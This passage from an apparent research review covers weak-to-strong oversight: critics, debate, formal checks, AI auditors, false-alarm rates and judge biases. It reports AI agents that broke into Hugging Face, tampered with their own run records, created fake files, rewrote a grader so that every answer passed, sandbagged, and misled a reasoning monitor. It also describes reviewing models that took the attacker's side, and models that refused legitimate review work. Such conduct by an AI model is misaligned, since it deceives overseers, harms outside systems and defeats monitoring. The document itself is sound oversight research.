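These examples also suggest why the debate added little after the first critique. In the three pairings that improved, judges gave the same verdict on 94% to 99% of tasks whether they read the full debate or only the answer and the critic's first message. An input that breaks a program is hard to find but easy to confirm, and once the judge has confirmed it, a rebuttal adds little. Stopping after one critique is also cheaper, at about 13 cents a puzzle with the two Gemini models, compared with 49 cents for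 the full debate.

Extra text alone did not help judges as much as a critic did. When the researchers gave judges two independent consultants on the programming problems, macro-F1 rose by a statistically insignificant 2.1 points for the larger Qwen judge and fell by 5.6 points for the smaller one.

The generation-verification gap did not predict which pairings would improve. Improvement depended on whether the critic had knowledge that the judge lacked. The strong models solved 60% to 74% of the tasks and gave correct verdicts on 76% to 91% of the answers. Accepting every answer would be right about as often as the proposer is, so the gap between these two rates is roughly the critic's advantage over accepting everything. The gap was positive in all five pairings, including the two where debate brought no improvement.

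### How far five pairings can go

With only five pairings, a measure unrelated to debate would still rank the three that improved above the other two one time in ten by chance. Both conditions also held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show whether both are necessary. The researchers acknowledge the small number of pairings and call their explanation a hypothesis. They add that the pairings that improved are also the most capable, so general ability, which the scaling laws for oversight use as their predictor, could explain some of the pattern.

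How much a critic helps depends on the prompt and the judge. The main prompt told judges to distrust the proposer's defence and look for counterexamples, and some judges responded by inventing bugs. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. When the researchers kept the main prompt but used the 122B model as the judge, the gain fell to 3.3. In both cases it shrank because the judge did better without a critic, while macro-F1 with a critic stayed between 0.83 and 0.85. A good critic therefore partly made up for a weak judge. The 35B judge scored 0.85 after reading one critique, higher than the 0.80 that the 122B judge scored when it saw only the answer.

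The evidence that judges check claims is also less reliable than the accuracy figures, because Claude Opus decided from the transcripts which verdicts involved real checking, and no person validated its decisions. A few misread transcripts could explain small differences between pairings, but not the drop from 82% to 31% for gpt-oss-20B.

A more serious limitation is that these critics had no incentive to mislead the judge. In the pairings that improved, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so using the critic's verdict directly would have given almost the same accuracy. A judge is needed because the critic may be untrustworthy. To test that case, researchers would need to use critics designed to endorse some wrong answers and count how often the judge detects the error.

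The researchers also chose tasks with unusually clear answers. In their earlier work on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks, debate raised the wrongful acceptance rate to 90%, from 30% when judges saw only the answer. They attribute this to faulty tests and unclear instructions, and a later review by language models found problems in 57% of the tasks. This is plausible, but much real work has unclear instructions too.

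### A weak critic of a strong author

Elasky and colleagues used a strong critic to help a weak judge. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead had a weak model criticise a strong model's answer, which the strong model then revised. The critic doesn't have to know the right answer. It might just suggest checking a boundary case or a condition that the answer seems to have missed.

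The strong model was Qwen3-8B on AIME, a mathematics competition, and Phi-4 on GPQA Diamond (science questions) and IFEval (following instructions). The critics were the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B and Phi-4-mini. The paper reports pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k final answers is right.

| Test | Alone, 1 answer | With critic, 1 revised answer | Alone, 16 answers | With critic, 8 revised answers | With critic, 16 revised answers |
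|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 71.67% | 75.00% | 86.67% | 85.00% | 90.00% |
| GPQA Diamond | 50.51% | 51.99% | 83.84% | 86.36% | 90.40% |
| IFEval | 61.61% | 72.11% | 77.82% | 88.05% | 90.76% |

The AIME score rose from 71.67% to 75.00% with a critic that scored only 40.00% when it tried the problems alone. There were just 60 problems, so the increase amounts to two more correct answers (45 instead of 43) and could easily be luck.

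The larger gains at 16 answers are less useful for oversight than they seem. Pass@16 counts a question as solved if at least one of the 16 answers is right, but a supervisor who can't check the answers would still have to choose one. The critic's gains for a single answer avoid this problem. They were 3.3 points on AIME, 1.5 on GPQA Diamond and 10.5 on IFEval.

Revision also takes extra computation because the strong model writes two answers for each revised one, so eight revised answers should be compared with 16 ordinary ones. In that comparison, the strong model does slightly better alone on AIME. The critic's advantage shrinks to 2.5 points on GPQA Diamond and remains about 10 points on IFEval.

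Even the IFEval gain may depend little on what the critic wrote. Jin and colleagues picked out critiques that had led the strong model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, where they could find any, and reused them on its other answers. Given these "worst" critiques, the model still scored 87.99% with 16 revised answers, keeping almost four-fifths of the gain. Much of the benefit may therefore come from giving the model a second attempt. The paper doesn't include the obvious test, which is to have the model revise without any critique. Saunders and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2022 and found no clear advantage for critiques.

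On GPQA Diamond, the content of the critiques seems to have mattered more. With 16 revised answers, the model scored 83.33% with the worst critiques, about the same as without a critic, and 92.42% with the best. But the researchers found the best critiques by looking for ones that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, which requires knowing the right answer.

The same problem affects their training method. They had the weak model criticise the strong model's answers and kept the critiques that led to a correct revision and passed a relevance check. They then trained the strong model to answer as if it had already seen those critiques. On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On 121 held-out GPQA questions, it rose from 38.2% to 42.7% after the sixth round of training, then fell to 39.3% by the tenth.

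A developer who can tell which revisions are correct already has most of what a supervisor provides, and could train the strong model directly on the known answers. The paper reports no comparison with that approach. Its results show that a weak model's comments can be useful for training when someone else can check the outcome, but not that a weak critic can replace that check.

### Checkers from another family

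A judge can be less capable if it makes different mistakes from the model it judges. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and another read the answer. They computed a surprise score from the probability the second model assigned to each token of the answer, without asking that model for a verdict. A single-token answer with a probability of 50% scores 1/0.5 = 2, and one with a probability of 2% scores 50. For longer answers, the score is the geometric average over the tokens.

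A second model's surprise at an answer can expose mistakes that the first model makes with full confidence, which the first model's own uncertainty can't. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the second model's surprise separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's uncertainty. Asking the second model directly whether an answer was right worked little better than guessing. On mathematics, having the second model answer the question itself and comparing the two answers scored 0.90, compared with 0.62 for surprise, but this requires the second model to redo the work.

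On MMLU, a larger lead in ability didn't make a checker more useful, and some of the best results came from pairing models of the same size from different families. Gorbett and Jana conclude that a checker from a different family can be useful without being more capable. The evidence is mixed, because models of the same size can differ in ability. In their best example, Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B with an AUROC of 0.90, but Qwen answered 72% of the questions correctly and OLMo 56%.

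On trivia questions, checkers did better the more capable they were than the model they checked, probably because they knew more of the facts. In one trivia pairing where the two were almost equally capable, the AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than guessing. A checker from a different model family may be useful even if it is only as capable as the model it checks, but the researchers never tested a less capable checker.

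### Formal checks

Another approach is to give the judge smaller questions and let a program combine the answers. In *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model turns a request into a list of simple facts to look up in the agent's run and a set of rules those facts must satisfy. The model writes the rules in Dafny, a language for proving programs correct, and an automatic solver checks whether they hold.

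Suppose a user asks for a trip to Paris for at most $800, with the hotel starting on the day the flight arrives. The agent books a flight that lands on 16 March and a hotel from 15 March, for $750 in total. A judge reading the whole run might see that the trip is under budget and miss that the hotel starts a day early. The system records the two dates, the cost and the budget separately, and the solver finds that the cost is within budget but the dates don't match.

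The most relevant test for weak supervision used a set of runs in which agents had fabricated results half the time, for instance by creating a fake file when they couldn't do a task. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time. Ordinary judges of various sizes were 78% to 85% accurate on runs by 7-billion-parameter agents but only 62% to 71% on runs by 72-billion-parameter agents. With formal checks, accuracy stayed above 90%, even when a 7-billion-parameter model supervised a 72-billion-parameter agent. A small model can check whether a particular fact appears in a run, however persuasive the agent's account is.

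The paper's comparison of methods is harder to interpret. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, formal checks improved accuracy by an average of 16.6 points over asking only for a verdict. But the labels treated as correct came from a majority vote of three frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5, so the scores measure agreement with models that could make the same mistakes as the judge.

It is also unclear how much the formal proof adds. Zhou and colleagues argue that it gives guarantees an ordinary Python script can't, but in the Paris example the solver only compares two dates and two prices. In their Python baseline, the judge wrote its own script, so the two methods differed in more than the proof. A better test would give the script the same facts and rules as the solver. The proof also can't detect wrong or missing inputs. If the model misreads the arrival date or leaves out a rule,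 the solver will correctly prove something irrelevant. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the remaining errors were of this kind.

A single instruction can sometimes improve a model's accuracy as a critic. In *The Oversight Gap* (September 2026), nine models looked for leaked customer data. Their average accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8% when their prompt told them to check that each value was the right kind for its field, which would expose, for example, a blood type given as a delivery address.

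### When a weaker supervisor helped

In all of these experiments, much of the ability the weak supervisor lacked came from another source. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, that source was the strong model's own knowledge. Weak labels helped most when GPT-4 already understood the task and its training let it disagree with the labels. They helped little with predicting people's preferences, possibly because the pretrained model doesn't represent that task as clearly.

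In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic had to be honest and better than the judge for critiques to help. The judge also had to be able to confirm an objection, but did not have to be able to solve the task. People can benefit from critiques in a similar way, as in the 2022 trial, where critiques helped labellers find more flaws in summaries. The evidence gives no reason to expect a benefit when the critic and the judge are equally good.

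A weak critic helped when the model that wrote the answer could make good use of a second attempt. Jin and colleagues showed this most clearly for instruction following. Training on those critiques also required known answers to filter out the bad critiques. Scout, the small model that learned to find mistakes in agents' runs, similarly depended on steps that people had already labelled.

Checkers from another model family helped when they didn't share the mistakes of the model they were checking and, at least for trivia, knew more than it did. Formal checks helped a 7-billion-parameter judge when the run contained evidence of deception and someone could state the rules in advance. The monitors in the September study also needed someone to tell them what to look for. Developers can do this for failures that have happened before, such as fake files and leaked addresses, but a stronger system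 may fail in ways that nobody has thought to write a rule for.

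## Observations from audits and reviews in real use

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had written rules for such a situation. About 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI then let three outsiders examine the records: two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

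Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had six days on OpenAI's premises to review about 1,300 runs, many of them millions of tokens long. If the average run were two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them all. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* describes how they gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

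The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set of runs, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. In each sweep, the model went through every run in pieces, listed the entries that showed the behaviour and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, then wrote up its conclusions. The investigators mostly read excerpts that an agent had picked out. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check.

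The investigators caught some errors late. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of runs. The investigators expect that other errors remain, and think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of them. But they lacked that time, and could not have done a similar investigation in six days without the agents.

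The agents' work is easiest to trust where the investigators could check it. For example, the agents helped write a program that estimated when each action took place. The investigators tested the program by hiding times they already knew and having it estimate them, and the median error was about 12 seconds. The investigators had no such test for whether an agent had meant to deceive anyone.

A sweep can also miss a good deal. Some agents had found a way to make their records show a different command from the one that ran. An early sweep for deception missed this, so the investigators added one for tampering. It found 96 affected runs, about 7% of the total, but missed several cases known from other evidence, including one by the agent that had started the main message board. The true share is probably higher. The tampering they saw consisted of small, obvious tests, but they could not rule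 out subtler cases.

### Reviewers that adopt the agent's viewpoint

Wijk and colleagues also warn that the reviewing model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose run it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The model that summarised this run did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. According to Semafor, a second reviewing agent then suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the agents were planning the attack.

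The investigators noticed no case in which a reviewing agent lied, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed one. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models known to have taken part in the incident, and accounted for about 5% of the agents involved. Greenblatt, who did most of the analysis of the runs, wrote afterwards that the reviewing agents were about as capable as the agents they reviewed. The investigation is therefore mainly evidence about a model judging agents of similar ability, and occasionally copies of itself. It provides little evidence about whether a much weaker model could have done the job.

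In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and they would have missed the incident it considered most worrying. The model in that incident, Claude Mythos 5, had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true.

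*Confidently Incorrect* (Klain, 2026) reports that a monitor flagged about 1% of a model's actions when it saw the model's reasoning and about 50% when it saw only the commands and their results. This difference isn't enough to recommend hiding the reasoning from monitors, because a monitor that sees less may also flag more harmless actions, and the two figures don't show how many of the flagged actions were harmless.

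It is also hard to know what a review has missed. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 runs and found three incidents. It overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was discovered only after staff came across that set while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then screened about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is somewhat reassuring, but we can't infer how many unknown incidents the search would miss from the fact that it found four known ones.

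Researchers can test how much an audit misses by planting cases for it to find. In an experiment described on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, an automated auditor examined a group of models that included three saboteurs. It exposed only one by itself. A person found the evidence against the other two by reading some of the records that scored highest for concerning behaviour. Three models are a very small sample, but the researchers knew how many saboteurs there were to find.

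Investigators of real incidents seldom have that advantage, and the incidents they study aren't a random sample. People investigate what somebody has noticed, so these cases leave out the failures that fooled every reviewer. The records from the Hugging Face incident were also chosen mainly because they mentioned the agents' message board, so they can't be used to estimate how often OpenAI's agents misbehave in general.

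### What a 5% false alarm rate means for a million runs

Records that people have already labelled allow a more direct test. METR's MALT dataset contains runs by frontier models on METR's software and research tasks, and human reviewers labelled some of the runs for misbehaviour. In October 2026, Hall and Thompson reported a pilot study for the newsletter Free Systems, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, that tested newer models as auditors of these runs.

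The audits covered two kinds of misbehaviour: reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a good score, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms. When an auditor gives each run a suspicion score, lowering the threshold for flagging catches more bad runs but also flags more sound ones. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

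These results are much better than those of the frontier judges on TRAVERSE, which flagged between 17% and 79% of sound runs. One likely reason is that some of the cheating in MALT is blatant. For example, every auditor caught a run in which OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that graded its work so that every answer would pass. The model wrote in its reasoning that the scorer would "believe every submission is correct". This reasoning was excellent evidence of cheating, but in the Mythos 5 incident the reasoning misled the monitor.

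The sandbagging figure is harder to apply to other cases because most of these came from telling a model to sabotage its task and then deleting the instruction from its reasoning. A model that sandbagged without being told to might leave different traces.

Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the runs. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have changed this, but they kept METR's original wording so the results would be comparable. METR's investigators had a related problem at OpenAI, where cybersecurity safety filters interfered with their analysis until the company gave them access without the filters.

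Even an auditor as good as the best ones in the pilot produces mostly false alarms when misbehaviour is rare. If a company runs agents a million times and 0.1% of the runs are bad, an auditor that catches 80% of the 1,000 bad runs finds 800. If it also flags 5% of the 999,000 sound runs, that adds 49,950 false alarms, so only about one flagged run in 63 is bad.

The table shows the same auditor at other rates of misbehaviour. The last row uses the rate Anthropic found in its first scan, six bad runs among 141,006.

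| Share of runs that are bad | Bad runs in a million | Caught | False alarms | Flagged runs that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 80,000 | 45,000 | 64% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8,000 | 49,500 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 800 | 49,950 | 1.6% |
| 0.004% | 43 | 34 | 49,998 | 0.07% |

The auditor is still useful when only 0.1% of runs are bad, because a flagged run is about 16 times as likely to be bad as a run picked at random. But reading all 50,750 flagged runs would take one person about 17,000 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. This assumes 20 minutes per run, the low end of what AgentRx's annotators typically needed.

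A second auditor could read the flagged runs first. If it had the same error rates as the first and made independent mistakes, it would leave 640 bad runs and about 2,500 false alarms, so one in five of the runs still flagged would be bad. That would be a big improvement, but independence is an optimistic assumption, because a harmless run that looks suspicious to one auditor will probably look suspicious to another. The second auditor would also miss 160 of the bad runs that the first one caught.

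### Estimating how common misbehaviour is

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested aren't suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every bad run, but could be extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Many of the alarms are false, but someone making such an estimate can subtract the expected number of false alarms without knowing which ones they are.

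Let c be the share of bad runs that the auditor catches, a its false alarm rate and x the unknown share of runs that are bad. The auditor flags a share q of all runs, where

q = cx + a(1 − x), so x = (q − a)/(c − a).

Suppose the auditor flags 80% of bad runs (c) and 5% of sound runs (a), and flags 12.5% of a large set of runs overall. The company can then work out that the share of bad runs (x) is about (12.5 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 10%, even though more than a third of the flagged runs are sound.

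Small errors in the assumed false alarm rate make the method much less reliable when misbehaviour is rare. If 0.1% of runs are bad, the auditor flags 5.075% of runs, and nearly all of those flags are false alarms. If the company believes the false alarm rate is 5% when it is really 5.1%, its estimate of the share of bad runs will be 0.23%, more than twice the true share. If the real rate is 4.9%, the estimate will be below zero. If 10% of runs were bad, the same errors would only move the estimate to about 10.1% or 9.9%.

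Measuring a false alarm rate of 5% to within 0.1 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 180,000 runs that are known to be sound. Few companies will have that many labels. They can track changes more easily. If the error rates stay the same, a rise in q means misbehaviour has become more common, even if nobody knows the exact value of a.

However, the error rates may change. In Li's study of code review, a judge's error rate depended heavily on which agent had written the patches. A catch rate measured on MALT may therefore be wrong for next year's agents. A company could check by having people label a random sample of new runs, including some that the auditor did not flag. In the example with 1,000 bad runs in a million, the 200 that the auditor misses are spread among 949,250 unflagged runs, so people would have to label about 4,700 unflagged runs, on average, to find one.

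### One rule among many

A company will want its auditor to look for many kinds of misbehaviour, and the obvious way is to give it a list. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) tested how such a list affects a judge's verdicts in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*. They gave six models 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's published specification of how its models should behave. Each model judged each conversation against one rule at a time, then against the whole list.

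The models were more lenient when they checked all 57 rules than when they checked only one. In one conversation, a parent asked whether melatonin was safe for a 10-year-old, and the assistant said that it generally was and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when it checked only the rule against giving regulated advice, but none when it checked all 57. In another example from Liao and colleagues, the assistant told someone who felt "a bit buzzed" to take the wheel from a drunker driver. GPT-OSS-120B classified this as encouraging illegal behaviour when given one rule, but as safe behaviour when given all 57.

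Depending on the model, the verdict changed by a statistically significant amount for 65% to 79% of the rules, nearly always towards leniency. When Liao and colleagues made the models write down a verdict for every rule before giving an overall one, the overall verdict almost always agreed with the individual ones. The list had therefore changed how the models judged the individual rules, rather than making them lose track of their conclusions.

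Liao and colleagues also report that the overall verdict contradicted the separate ones in roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules and in 40% to 80% with all 57. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because a single violation in the separate checks counts as a violation of the whole list. If a judge wrongly reports a violation in 2% of separate checks, and these errors are independent, it will report at least one false violation in 68% of conversations with 57 rules. The comparison of individual rules doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence of leniency.

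Neither comparison shows which verdict is right. Many of the largest changes involved rules such as "Be warm" or "Be concise and conversational", which a judge may sensibly relax when something else would suit the conversation better, so the judge with one rule could be too strict about them. Leniency also affected rules about preventing imminent harm and staying within an agreed scope, where it is more worrying because those rules are meant to hold regardless of the conversation.

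Making the judge go through the rules one by one reduced the inconsistency for three models and increased it for two. Asking about each rule separately, as METR's investigators did with their twelve sweeps, is a more reliable way to get the stricter reading. This requires a pass through the records for each rule, and each pass produces its own false alarms.

### Favour for a model's own answers

Judges can also be lenient towards particular models, including themselves. This is hard to measure because a strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to rule this out in a study of 20 models. Two other models scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers to the same question as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points.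 They compared how often a judge picked its own answer from such a pair with a baseline from pairs written by other models.

More capable models were not reliably fairer judges. Some of the best at telling good answers from bad ones also strongly preferred their own. Having judges compare answers on several qualities, instead of giving one overall verdict, reduced this bias by 31.5% on average.

The scores that defined "equally good" were rough. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. If the scorers consistently underrated one model's style, that model would seem biased whenever it disagreed with them, although rough scores alone wouldn't make judges favour their own answers.

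Judges also seem to prefer their own answers even when they aren't told which ones are theirs. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that judges of medical answers ranked their own higher than outside judges did, and that showing them who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect. Hiding the names is therefore unlikely to fix the problem. Judges may have this preference because a model writes the kind of answer it rates highly, so it overlooks the same errors when judging that it makes when writing.

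Both studies concern the quality of answers, and an auditor that prefers its own prose may still report its own misconduct. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether models judge others from the same company more leniently. Until this is known, it seems sensible to include a model from another company in any audit, though METR's investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of theirs.

### People as the weaker supervisor

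*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to point out errors in code written by ChatGPT. It was an early attempt to help people supervise code that they might not be able to check alone. For part of the training data, contractors inserted bugs into code and described them, so the researchers had known flaws to look for.

CriticGPT caught more bugs than the contractors whom OpenAI paid to review code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the models also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. The contractors contributed mainly by rejecting bad criticisms, a job that the later debate experiments also left to the judge.

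AI reviewers have become part of ordinary software work. OpenAI reported in December 2025, in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, that its engineers changed their code in response to a little over half of its reviewer's comments. The company chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop reading a tool's comments if they are often wrong. When Anthropic introduced a code review tool in March 2026, it reported that the share of its own code changes that received substantive comments had risen from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

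These figures suggest that engineers find the comments useful, but they are weak evidence of how well the code is checked. An engineer may change code because it is quicker than arguing, and may ignore a wrong comment without marking it as wrong. More importantly, nobody marks a bug that neither the reviewer nor the engineer noticed, so a reviewer could accept most wrong patches and still get very few complaints. Shen and colleagues could count such misses because they had stricter tests, and their reviewers accepted more than half of the wrong patches.

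Both companies also sell the tools and choose which figures to publish. A more informative trial would assign code changes at random to review with or without the tool and count the bugs that turn up over the following months. It would still miss bugs that never turn up, but the two groups would be comparable.

### Mathematics faster than people can check it

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model was given about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error the day after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

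Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, but that counts only what came to light in a day, not how many of the manuscripts contain errors. The model can produce proofs much faster than the people qualified to judge them can read them. If a specialist needed a week to check each paper, checking them all once would take one person about 14 years without holidays, and many of the papers need a specialist in a particular field.

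A computer can take over much of this checking. About 45% of the papers came with computer-checkable proof code, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Where that code covers a whole result, the program will catch any sign error, and people need to check only the formal statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. People still need to check the other papers, roughly 400, by hand or formalise them.
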